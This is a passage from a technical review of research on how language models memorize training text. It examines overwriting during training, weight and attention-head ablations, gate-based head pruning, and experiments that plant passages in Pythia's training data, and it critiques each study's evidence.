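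However, part of this pattern follows arithmetically from the loss on these passages, which levels off after about 5,000 steps. If a passage has thousands of copies and training on each one lowers its loss a little, training on other data in between must raise the loss by the same amount to keep it level. Three copies lower a passage's loss very little overall, so the other data has almost nothing to cancel. The measurement is consistent with the overwriting account, but it does not show what would happen if the model stopped seeing copies.

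Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Hubble*. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted chosen texts up to 256 times, but only during certain stretches of training. A model that received all the insertions in the first quarter of training had not memorized the texts by the end, while one that received them all in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received them throughout. Because Wei and colleagues assigned the texts and the number of copies at random, this is stronger evidence for overwriting than the alignments are. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* describes a similar advantage for late data in OLMo-2 13B, even where the model had seen that data fewer times.

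These results seem to contradict the original *Pythia* paper, which found that memorized sequences are spread evenly over the training order. However, most memorized sequences are recited ones, which have copies throughout the data, so the position of one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on the text.

The claim that rare passages escape overwriting is less secure. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted documents into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training and compared the result with a run that was otherwise identical. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps, at most 21% of the peak effect on the model's predictions was left at the end. Most of these documents appeared only once, so rare text does fade. The recollected passages, by contrast, are on the list because they were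 still extractable when training finished. Their near-zero alignment with other data may describe the few rare passages that survive, and not rare passages in general. (Whether a single appearance is ever enough for exact recall is a separate dispute.)

Recall also fluctuates during training, even though the loss curves are smooth. Leybzon and Kervadec found that most of the sequences the final OLMo-7B model reproduced had become extractable 15 to 20 separate times over the 112 checkpoints. When the model lost a sequence, it sometimes got only a few words wrong and sometimes wrote something completely different. OLMo's data contains few duplicates, so the model can evidently recover a passage without seeing another copy of it, but they could not explain how.

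*Memorization Without Overfitting*, an earlier study, reported that larger models memorize faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues did not find that larger models memorize faster, but their measurements suggest why they forget less. Other data and weight decay work against memorization less strongly in larger Pythia models, and in the largest ones weight decay even helps memorization slightly on average.

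### Low layers and MLPs

Sensitivity and self-alignment were both highest in the lower layers. The overwriting of recited passages was also concentrated there, in layers 0 to 3 of Pythia-1B's 16. Among component types, the MLPs contributed most to self-alignment for both recited and recollected passages.

The MLPs contribute more partly because they hold about two-thirds of the weights inside Pythia's layers, which would raise their share of almost any total. The comparison with the controls is more informative, because the MLP contribution there was only about half as large. High sensitivity in low layers is also expected, since a change there passes through all the later layers. Eichin and colleagues describe memorization as spread across the model, with peaks in certain regions.

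*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) arrives at a similar account of other models by a different method. It reports that the probability of the correct token rises gradually through the early layers and then jumps in the late ones, for both memorized and unmemorized text. The paper hypothesizes that early layers set up exact recall and late layers turn the result into output. This would also help explain how Menta and colleagues could stop recall by switching off attention in late layers.

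### Zeroing 16,000 weights

Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's contribution to learning the 64 memorized passages. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero in the finished model to test whether recall depended on them.

At first the ranking consisted largely of weights from the input embedding table, which turns each token into its initial vector. Setting these weights to zero damaged predictions on the control text as quickly as it damaged recall. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the high embedding scores were an artifact of training and excluded the embeddings from then on. The decision is reasonable, but it also means that a high score alone doesn't show that a weight has a special role in recall.

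The method worked well without the embeddings. Removing 0.02% of Pythia-1B's internal weights, chosen using scores accumulated only up to step 2,000, brought the number of reproduced passages close to zero. With scores from later in training, removing 0.002% (about 16,000 of 806 million weights) was enough. In the smaller ablations, the loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1, or at most 11% higher perplexity. Replacing the weights with an average value instead of zero worked about as well, and an effective number of weights was found for each model up to 2.8 billion parameters.

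The main weakness is that Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the ablation. Sixteen thousand weights is about 250 per passage, so the ablation might work by damaging each passage separately, with little effect on the model's other memorized text. Choosing the weights with half of the passages and testing on the other half would show whether they matter for memorized text in general. Eichin and colleagues did compare their selection with random sets of the same size, but that is an easy test to pass, as it was for GPT-Neo.

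They also judged the memorized passages by exact recall but the controls by average loss, which is much less sensitive to slight damage. They did record how many of the tokens the model generated for the controls changed, which is a fairer comparison, but they based their argument on the loss.

### Head 0 in layer 0

Most of the weights they removed were in attention layers. The updates from different recited passages also pointed in similar directions, and until about step 20,000 this similarity came largely from attention in the lower layers. Both observations suggested a mechanism that many passages share. Their method could not score individual heads, so they took the three attention layers where the updates were most similar across passages and zeroed each head in those layers, one at a time.

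Zeroing most heads in Pythia-1B made little difference, but zeroing head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones extractable. It also raised the loss on the controls by around 0.25, which is about 28% higher perplexity. Eichin and colleagues write that this leaves large parts of the model intact, and they compare the head to the one in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. But 28% is a large increase for one head out of 128, and it shows that the model also uses head 0 for ordinary text. The head holds roughly two million weights, more than a hundred times as many as the smallest successful ablation removed, and that ablation did less harm to the controls.

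It is unclear how much of the collapse general damage could explain. Even the intact model could not reproduce some of the 64 passages exactly, so the count probably fell from the fifties to 6. If errors were spread evenly, a model that still got 93% of the tokens right would produce a fall of that size. But an increase of 0.25 in loss, applied equally to every token, would only reduce a probability of 0.99 to about 0.77, and the model would still recall the passages. So either the damage was concentrated on certain tokens, as it often is, or it was worse for memorized text than for the controls. Comparing the rise in loss on both kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations.

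Learning is greatest in the MLPs, while the effective ablations are mostly in attention. These results are compatible because they measure different things. In an invented example, suppose the memory of each passage is spread over 10,000 MLP weights that no other passage uses, each contributing one unit of learning, while 100 attention weights contribute five units each to every passage. For any single passage, the MLPs account for 10,000 of the 10,500 units, or 95%. But the ranking adds up each weight's contributions over all 64 passages, so an MLP weight scores 1, an attention weight scores 320, and the attention weights rank highest. Removing them disrupts recall of all 64 passages, even though the MLPs hold nearly all of the stored text.

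Pythia's design makes head 0 a plausible bottleneck of this kind. Within each layer, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token. Layer 1 can get information about earlier tokens only through the eight heads of layer 0. If one of those heads carries most of the information that later MLPs use to recognize a passage, zeroing it would prevent the model from retrieving the passage, even though the passage would still be stored. This would match the one-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues, in which attention supplied a general code for each string and the MLP stored the content. However, this explanation is inferred from the architecture, and Eichin and colleagues did not test what information the head carries.

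The ablations based on early scores support the same conclusion. By step 2,000 the model had trained on only about 2% of the data, which could not have included most of the recollected passages. Weights that already stood out by then, and later proved necessary for recall, are more likely to be part of general machinery for recalling any passage than to store particular ones.

The single-head result held in the models of up to a billion parameters and failed from 1.4 billion upward. The result for the 160-million-parameter model is doubtful, because Prashanth and colleagues excluded that model from their own study after its list of memorized text turned out to be an outlier, possibly because of a bug. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, but the method worked only in the smaller one, so the number of heads alone does not explain the failure.

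Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism, with several copies of it. But they zeroed only heads in the three layers where the passages' updates were most similar, and in the larger models those layers are higher up. A simpler explanation is therefore possible, that a head in layer 0 could still be a bottleneck in the larger models but wasn't among the heads they zeroed.

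## Removing attention heads that a benchmark does not need

Eichin and colleagues could stop recall by zeroing a single head, but only in models of up to a billion parameters. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Aryan Chowdhury and Riza Batista-Navarro studied larger models and removed hundreds of heads at once. They looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at a standard benchmark, then checked whether it could still recite its training data. They did not use any memorized text to choose the heads.

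After the removal of attention heads that the benchmark did not need, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) kept its benchmark score but lost more than 90% of its memorized passages. If recall used exactly the same parts as ordinary prediction, the model should have kept most of those passages.

### Gates that switch heads off

The method gives each head a gate, which multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0. The gate of head $h$ in layer $l$ depends on a number $\alpha_{l,h}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, and the gate is on if the value is above 0.5. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro froze the model's weights and trained only these numbers, to minimize

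$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}\big) + \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

The first term compares the loss on benchmark text with and without the gates. It is zero as long as the gated model predicts the text at least as well as the intact one. The second term adds a small penalty for every head that stays on. With $\lambda$ set to 0.0001, a head should stay on if removing it would raise the loss by much more than that, unless other removals have lowered the loss enough to offset the increase.

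A gate that is either on or off gives no usable gradient, so they ran the model with hard gates and computed gradients as if each gate had its smooth sigmoid value. Training started with every head on and lasted 1,000 steps of eight sequences each. They kept the gates from the step with the lowest loss relative to the intact model, then scored the result on separate text from the same benchmark.

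They did this for two benchmarks. WikiText-103 measures perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA mainly measures accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model, and averaged the results. The table gives the number of passages each model reproduced from 32-token prompts.

| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Score: intact | Score: gates | Score: random | Passages: intact | Passages: gates | Passages: random |
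|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| GPT-2-XL, LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 61.3% | 61.5% | 20.1% | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
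| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 78.1% | 77.6% | 41.0% | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

One of the two random-removal results for GPT-2-XL is almost certainly a mistake. Both rows give a count of 330, although one model lost 729 heads and the other 558. The rows also match for 16-token prompts (140) and 50-token prompts (910). Averages over different random selections would not match three times, so one row was probably copied from the other. The comparison with random removal is more reliable for the Pythia models.

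GPT-2-XL became better at predicting Wikipedia after losing 61% of its heads, but its perplexity of 9.16 doesn't show that the 729 removed heads were useless. Gates trained on Wikipedia text probably adapt the model to Wikipedia to some extent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) found, in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, that learning which of a model's weights to switch off works about as well as fine-tuning them, though masking individual weights allows much finer adjustment than 1,200 gates. The rule for choosing the final gates also favours any set that lowers the loss.

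### What else the pruned models lost

In the Pythia models, the gates removed at least as much memorized text as random pruning did, while protecting the benchmark score from the damage that random pruning causes. This could be because recall relies on heads that ordinary prediction doesn't need. But the same result would be expected if the gates protected little besides Wikipedia text, in which case the model would also have lost much of its ability on code or legal prose.

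Telling these cases apart requires testing the pruned models on a third kind of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's score only on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so the models pruned using WikiText have no LAMBADA score. They had also collected training passages that the models do not reproduce, and could have measured the loss on those before and after pruning. They acknowledge that two benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as factual recall.

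Removing heads that a benchmark does not need may still damage other abilities. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe a head in Llama 2-7B whose removal hardly affects the loss on Wikipedia but clearly raises it on code from GitHub. Gates trained on WikiText could switch off a head like this with no apparent harm. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned individual weights and found that models became noticeably worse at answering factual questions from memory once more than 30% of the weights were gone. When the prompt supplied the necessary information, models could still do the tasks with 60–70% of the weights removed. A benchmark that depends mostly on information in the prompt might therefore not reveal a large loss of stored knowledge.

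The share of heads removed is also high compared with estimates of how many are idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for idle heads in 14 models, separately for each input. On average, they could zero a little over 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. The models and selection methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the heads the gates removed were active.

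The fragility of exact match is at most a partial explanation for these losses, because if pruning had made every token slightly less reliable, long continuations would have suffered most. In GPT-2-XL, the WikiText gates left intact 6% of the 16-token continuations, 9% of the 32-token ones and 23% of the 50-token ones. Longer prompts may help the model continue a passage correctly. Some of the surviving passages may also be repetitive, so the model can predict the rest from the prompt. That would help explain why even the randomly pruned model, which could barely predict English, still completed 910 passages of 50 tokens.

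### Whether different sets of heads show that memorization is spread out

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro consider memorization distributed across attention because the WikiText and LAMBADA gates removed different sets of heads and both greatly reduced recall. But they don't report how much the sets overlap. In GPT-2-XL, the two sets contain 729 and 558 of the 1,200 heads, so they share at least 87, and recall could depend on some of those.

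A small group of essential heads could also produce the results of random removal. Suppose each passage needs four particular heads, and losing any one of them breaks recall. Removing 249 of 1,024 heads at random leaves all four in place about a third of the time, which is close to the 37% of passages that Pythia-2.8B still reproduced. If the researchers reported the five random runs separately, the results could help show whether different passages need the same heads. If they do, most passages would survive in some runs and almost none in others, whereas if each passage needs different heads, a similar share would survive in every run.

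A difference between two sets of gates is also weak evidence about memorization in particular. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained similar gates on Llama 3 models, with ten random seeds for each task. Across the tasks, 84% of heads helped or hurt performance in at least one run. But on syntax and commonsense tasks, fewer than 5% of heads helped in every run in most models. A head that is unnecessary in one run can matter in another, depending on which other heads remain, so two sets of gates might differ even if both were trained on WikiText alone.

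Nam and colleagues also tried a design better suited to studying memorization. They trained gates to make a model fail at one version of each of five tasks while still performing another version, and then tested the gates on a sixth task. For memorization, a researcher could train gates to stop a model from reciting half of the memorized passages while preserving its performance on a broad sample of ordinary text, then test recall on the other half. If the model also failed to recall those passages, that would be much better evidence that some heads are dedicated to recall.

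### Sharp attention and agreement between heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also propose a mechanism. They count a head as saturated at a position if it puts more than 95% of its attention on a single token. Saturation was 1.40 times as common on memorized text as on other training text in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as common in GPT-2-XL. Different saturated heads also favoured the same token more often on memorized text.

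In their account, the model becomes unusually confident when attention heads push it toward the same next token. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest next-token scores. For Pythia-2.8B, the average gap was 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. These gaps make the top token about 6,600 times and 7 times as probable as the runner-up, respectively. After pruning with the WikiText gates, the gap fell to 3.60 on memorized text and 1.86 on other text, and the saturation ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.22. GPT-2-XL showed the same pattern.

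They describe this evidence as correlational, and the confidence gap is weaker evidence than that description suggests. They averaged the gap over every token the model generated, but once a model departs from a memorized passage, it writes ordinary text with ordinary confidence. If the pruned Pythia model were as confident as before on a quarter of the positions and wrote ordinary text on the rest, its average gap would be about 3.6. The smaller gap could therefore simply result from failed recall.

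Another possible explanation for saturation is that the heads are idle. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token when they are not needed, and their output is then close to zero because that token carries very little signal for them to copy. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 77% of GPT-2-XL's heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. If two idle heads each put over 0.95 of their attention there, they count as saturated and in agreement. Guo and colleagues argue that heads go idle where the model can predict the next token without them, which is often true of memorized text. So the higher counts may partly reflect idle heads. Repeating the counts without the first token would help to settle this.

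After pruning, the average entropy of attention in Pythia-2.8B, a measure of how widely heads spread their weight, rose from 2.08 to 3.65 on memorized text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads changed what the remaining ones received. They reject the explanation that pruning mostly removed low-entropy heads, because the training objective does not use entropy. But the gates could still favour removing such heads indirectly, since idle heads have low entropy and are easy to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that focus on the first token tend to be in highly redundant parts of a network. Even if all the removed heads had zero entropy, the average for the other 628 would have been only 3.39 before pruning, so at least some of the rise must come from changes in the surviving heads.

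The proposal builds on *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis, 2023), which proves that, under certain assumptions about the inputs, one attention layer with $H$ heads can memorize at least $H(r-1)+1$ examples, where $r$ is the smaller of the context length and the dimension of a head's keys. In the proof, each head handles its own group of examples, and saturation keeps it from interfering with the others. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead treat saturation as the way a head retrieves a particular token. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

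### Switching off attention in high layers

Menta and colleagues reduced recall by switching off attention in late layers. Their evidence that general ability survived is stronger, because they did not train their intervention on a benchmark and they scored every edited model on five benchmarks. They tested 15,000 heavily memorized sequences for each model family, with 50-token continuations for GPT-Neo and 32-token ones for Pythia. The intervention also lowered the share of individual tokens the models got right, so the result does not depend on exact match alone.

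Editing a single layer had less effect in larger models, so Menta and colleagues also switched off attention in a quarter of the layers at once. Exact recall fell almost to zero in all six models whichever quarter they chose, so recall depends on attention throughout the network. Switching off attention in the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least.

Menta and colleagues expected that zeroing attention would make the models produce gibberish, so they made each position attend only to itself instead. This adds information as well as removing it. A head that had been attending to the first token, and contributing little, now adds content from the current token. Some of the lost recall could be due to this added content.

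Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, also found that damaging late layers did less harm to ordinary prediction. They removed the smallest weights from Pythia models and tested 5,000 training sequences. In Pythia-2.8B, pruning the last quarter of the layers reduced the share of memorized sequences from 1.5% to 0.5% and raised perplexity from 9.32 to 9.99. Pruning the first quarter reduced the share to 0.69% and raised perplexity to 11.01. These shares are only about 75, 25 and 35 sequences, so the difference in recall between pruning late and early layers is uncertain. Pruning attention weights throughout the model, without gates trained to protect a benchmark, reduced the share furthest, to 0.3%, but substantially harmed ordinary prediction, raising perplexity to 12.93.

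*Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), offers a possible reason why removing late layers harms performance less. They trained small image-recognition networks to distinguish memorized from unmemorized text using the attention patterns of Pythia models. For memorized passages that the model could not largely guess from the prompt, the most informative patterns were in the last layers, where tokens attended to nearby tokens. For unmemorized text, the middle layers were more informative. Dentan and colleagues did not remove any layers to test their importance. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not report which layers the removed heads came from, so it is also unclear whether the gates in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* exploited the same difference.

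## Planting new passages in Pythia's training data

The pruning and ablation experiments used text that a model had already memorized. Such text differs from other text in style, number of copies and predictability. Huang and colleagues instead chose their own passages and planted them in the training data of Pythia models. They also trained matching models without the passages as controls. They conclude that reciting memorized text is partly ordinary text prediction, and their study is the main statement of that view.

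### Two models from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues continued training two copies of a published Pythia checkpoint on the original data, in the original order. They left the data unchanged for the control model. For the exposed model, they replaced a training example with a planted passage at regular intervals. Planted text made up less than 0.04% of the data in their main comparison, so the two models should differ little except in what they learned from the passages.

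The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each from web content published after the Pile's cutoff at the end of 2020: Wikipedia articles, BBC news, research papers, quotations from novels, and code in new programming languages. No passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a second version of each passage by shuffling its tokens.

To score a passage, they prompted the model with stretches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from it, generated 64 more tokens by greedy decoding, and recorded the longest run that matched the passage. This score is less brittle than 32-extractability, because a wrong token lowers it instead of turning a success into a failure. But it is the best result from several hundred prompts, so it includes some lucky guesses.

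Because computing power was limited, the training runs differed in some ways from Pythia's real training. The main runs used 256-token examples instead of 2,048-token ones, and batches of 128 examples for the 160-million-parameter model and 40 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, instead of 1,024. A planted passage therefore made up 1/128 or 1/40 of its batch. In real training, a passage of that length would make up 1/8,192 of the batch, so each appearance would influence the update much less.

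### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

Huang and colleagues continued training both models from three checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, with new passages planted in the data. A passage appeared once in every 50,000 or every 10,000 examples. They measured recall after 40 appearances for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. Models trained from later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. Each model had the same learning rate from every checkpoint, so Pythia's falling learning rate can't explain the difference.

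The larger model also memorized more than the smaller one, from half as many appearances. That comparison is less secure because each passage made up about three times as large a share of the larger model's batches. In a separate test of passages that appeared only once, smaller batches led to longer recall.

The models memorized the original passages better than the shuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, which did not at either planting rate. The gap narrowed when passages appeared more often, especially in the smaller model. Huang and colleagues infer that a model relies on structure it has learned from language when it memorizes a passage.

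But a shorter match doesn't mean the model stored less information. Suppose a model already gives each correct token of an English passage a probability of 1/8, which leaves 3 bits per token to learn, and each token of the shuffled version a probability of 1/1,024, which leaves 10 bits. Learning 40 tokens of the original would then take 120 bits, the same as learning 12 shuffled tokens. Huang and colleagues report that perplexity fell faster on the memorized shuffled passages than on the originals, as it would if the model were learning more per token. So general language skill may mainly reduce how much a model has to store, but the model still has to store the rest somewhere.

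### Whether one appearance is enough

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model reproduces text that seems to appear only once in its training data, this is probably an illusion. They tested Pythia-6.9B on a million training sequences and found about 9,000 that it could continue correctly for at least 32 tokens. In a sample of 2,500 of these, 94% appeared at least once per five million training examples, or roughly 29 times in a full run. They sorted the remaining 6% by hand into four types.

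| Type | Share | What the text is like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | A standard form whose variable part is in the prompt | Program code that repeats a name from the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A verse of Psalm 91 with verse numbers |
| Induction | 17% | A repeating or counting pattern | Rows of rising numbers |
| Composition | 8% | Common pieces combined by a rule in the prompt | A list of medical abbreviations and their full names |

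The model did memorize the psalm, but from other copies. The other three types don't require memory of the particular passage. In one case, the model continues a prompt containing the abbreviation SGOT with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next entry in the list. The exact sequence appears once in the Pile. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab ran a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that sequence and got the same output.

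It is less clear how well this explanation holds for the whole group. The study's main text says that an earlier checkpoint could already generate such sequences exactly, but the appendix says that it could generate the sequence "or a close variant". If the checkpoint could generate only a close variant, the single appearance may have supplied the last few details needed for exact recall.

Huang and colleagues also tested recall of passages that appeared only once. They put each of 16 passages into one batch, trained for 200 steps, and checked recall every 10 steps. With batches of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled at most 12±3.7 tokens, compared with about 5 from shuffled passages. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the passage appeared.

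The conditions favored memorization. Compared with real training, the learning rate was about twice as high, and the passage made up about 73 times as large a share of its batch. The passage was also in the first batch after the optimizer was newly started, and they note elsewhere that a new optimizer gives the first batches too much influence. So the test is good evidence that a typical passage does not become extractable from a model of this size after one appearance in training.

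The experiment provides much less evidence about unusual passages. Prashanth and colleagues counted 210,314 recollected sequences among those Pythia-6.9B memorized, or about one in 700 of the sequences in its training run. If passages like these are equally rare among new texts, a sample of 16 has only about a 2% chance of containing one.

The studies also measure different things. Recollection includes sequences with up to five copies, so most recollected sequences could have appeared more than once. Pythia's training run goes through the deduplicated Pile about one and a half times, so a sequence with only one copy has roughly an even chance of appearing twice.

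Near-copies could narrow the gap further. Eichin and colleagues took their counts from a list of exact copies of each 32-token continuation, which leaves out any copy with even one changed token. Examples from Prashanth and colleagues show how much this can miss. They list only four copies of a passage from the Gospel of Luke and two of a list of factors for deciding child custody. The custody text includes paragraph numbers from one court opinion, so the same legal wording in another opinion would not be counted.

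Removing exact copies from the training data is a stronger test than counting them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) started with a set of models trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They listed the 50-token sequences that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers checked a small random selection of these and found near-copies of every one still in the data. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the retrained models still completed about 1% of the listed sequences, and a larger share of those were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

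Many of the sequences in such a test probably have many copies and variants. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-1B for text that the model could complete in the same way, much of what it found was licences and boilerplate. The 40% is therefore not an estimate for rare text, but it does show that a model can have had a lot of relevant training on a sequence whose exact count is low or even zero.

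Near-copies also help a model learn text that has no other source. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing ten copies of invented 100-token passages. They used the model's loss to tell those passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, the score was still 0.87. They also found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile have at least one near-copy with four or fewer changes. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60–80% of the effect of exact ones. These experiments measured traces of training, which appear well before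 a model can recall text exactly.

Prashanth and colleagues found evidence against the near-copy explanation. Rare sequences with many close textual matches were no more likely to be memorized than others, and sometimes less likely. But they selected matches by the similarity of the prompts. If many texts begin almost identically and then diverge, the prompt no longer determines the continuation, so exact recall becomes harder even if the model has learned all of the wording. Their result still rules out the idea that more near-copies always mean more memorization.

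The findings of Huang and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues are therefore compatible. Near-copies probably explain a large part of recollection, but it is unknown whether they explain all of it. Retraining a model without the few exact copies of the sequences it recollects would show how many of those sequences it needs the exact copies to recollect.

### Which recited tokens depend on the prompt

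If a model stored a passage as a single unit that the prompt retrieves, every recited token should depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. They ran an exposed model on a prompt and the part of the passage it had recited so far. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token in one layer with the state from a random Pile sequence at the same position, then checked whether the next token stayed the same. They repeated this for every prompt token, every layer and many random sequences.

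Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ that leave recited token $t$ unchanged. The token's dependence on the prompt is then

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

If some location always breaks the prediction when its state changes, $d_t$ is 1. If no location matters, it is 0. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but that contradicts the statement beside it that the first recited token always scores 1.)

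Many recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, and the share of tokens that depended on it decreased as the recitation went on. In the *Harry Potter* sentence, "thank" depended on the prompt, including the name "Dursley", while "much" depended only on the recited words "thank" and "very". In other passages, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the prompt, as in GPT-Neo. The pattern was similar for 50 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorized from the Pile.

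Huang and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. "Much" fits this account, since any competent model would continue "thank you very" that way. But a token that doesn't depend on the original prompt may still be memorized, because the words already recited also identify the passage, and the model could use them to retrieve the next stored piece. Replacing one state at a time can also miss a real dependence. If "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" are each enough to identify the book, the model can lose either one and still continue the passage.

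They also conclude that the prompt triggers recall through abstract features rather than particular words, because replacing middle-layer states still changed the output. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since middle-layer states can still encode which word was in the prompt, and replacing them removes that information too.

Changing the words of the prompt is a better test. Pythia-6.9B still recited the sentence when the couple became "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one", and when Privet Drive became Oak Street, so recall does not require an exact match or one particular rare word. But similar meaning was not always enough. The model recited the sentence after "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive", but when the prompt kept the original phrase "of number four", it wrote instead that the Weasleys were expecting their first child. Changing "proud" to "glad" also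 prevented recitation in one version. Across the tests, replacing a word with a related one preserved recall more often than replacing it with a random one.

### Moving states from one model to the other

Huang and colleagues next tested how much of the computation behind recall depends on weights trained on the passage. They ran both 160-million-parameter models on the same prompt and copied internal states from the exposed model into the control model. If the control model then produced the memorized token, its own weights must have been able to do the rest of the computation.

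The analysis began with about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages, some of them shuffled. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, although it had never trained on the passages. The share was presumably higher for the unshuffled passages alone. The rest of the analysis excluded the correctly predicted tokens, so the results apply only to tokens that the control model could not predict.

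For each layer, they tested the MLP in three steps, copying states at every token of the prompt:

1. They copied the residual stream entering the layer and the layer's attention output, but kept the MLP output that the control had computed from its own input. The share of memorized tokens produced is $p_{\text{none}}$.
2. They also gave the control's MLP the input that the exposed model's MLP had received. The control's weights processed it, and the share became $p_{\text{in}}$.
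3. They copied the exposed model's MLP output as well, so that this layer's result came entirely from the exposed model. This share is $p_{\text{out}}$.

The measure $R$ is the fraction of the MLP's effect that the control's weights can reproduce:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the three shares are 10%, 40% and 60%. Given the same input, the exposed model's MLP adds 50 percentage points and the control's adds 30, so $R$ is 30/50, or 0.6. The test for attention is the same, with attention and MLP swapped. $R$ means little when its denominator is close to zero, because the component then has almost no effect to reproduce.

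$R$ was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, but only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues write that these components likely store memorized information, and they note that this agrees with the low-layer result in GPT-Neo. Eichin and colleagues also found the most learning and overwriting in low layers. The main study supporting general machinery therefore also found some concentration of memory, though only a partial one, since the control's components still reproduce about 30% of the effect in those layers.

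The high $R$ values elsewhere support a narrower conclusion than the one Huang and colleagues draw. They show that a layer that never trained on a passage can usefully process a memorized signal from lower layers that did. But each test replaces only one component, and the losses could compound if all were replaced. If the control's version preserved 60% of the effect in each of 12 layers and the losses multiplied, replacing all 12 would leave 0.6¹², or 0.2%, of the effect. Replacing every component actually gives the control model itself, which can't predict any of the tokens in the analysis. Recall of these tokens therefore depends entirely on weight changes from training on the planted text. The high $R$ values suggest that those changes are spread over many layers, each of which also does general work.

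The control lacks the passages but is otherwise an ordinary Pythia model, so changing the exposed model's weights to match the control's would remove the passages without damage. A developer who has only the exposed model doesn't know what change to make. Deleting whole heads or neurons would remove general abilities along with the memory, and the deletion methods that Huang and colleagues tested often failed. Their experiments show that the passages are "entangled" with the rest of the model in the sense of being hard to separate from it, but they don't show that separation is impossible.

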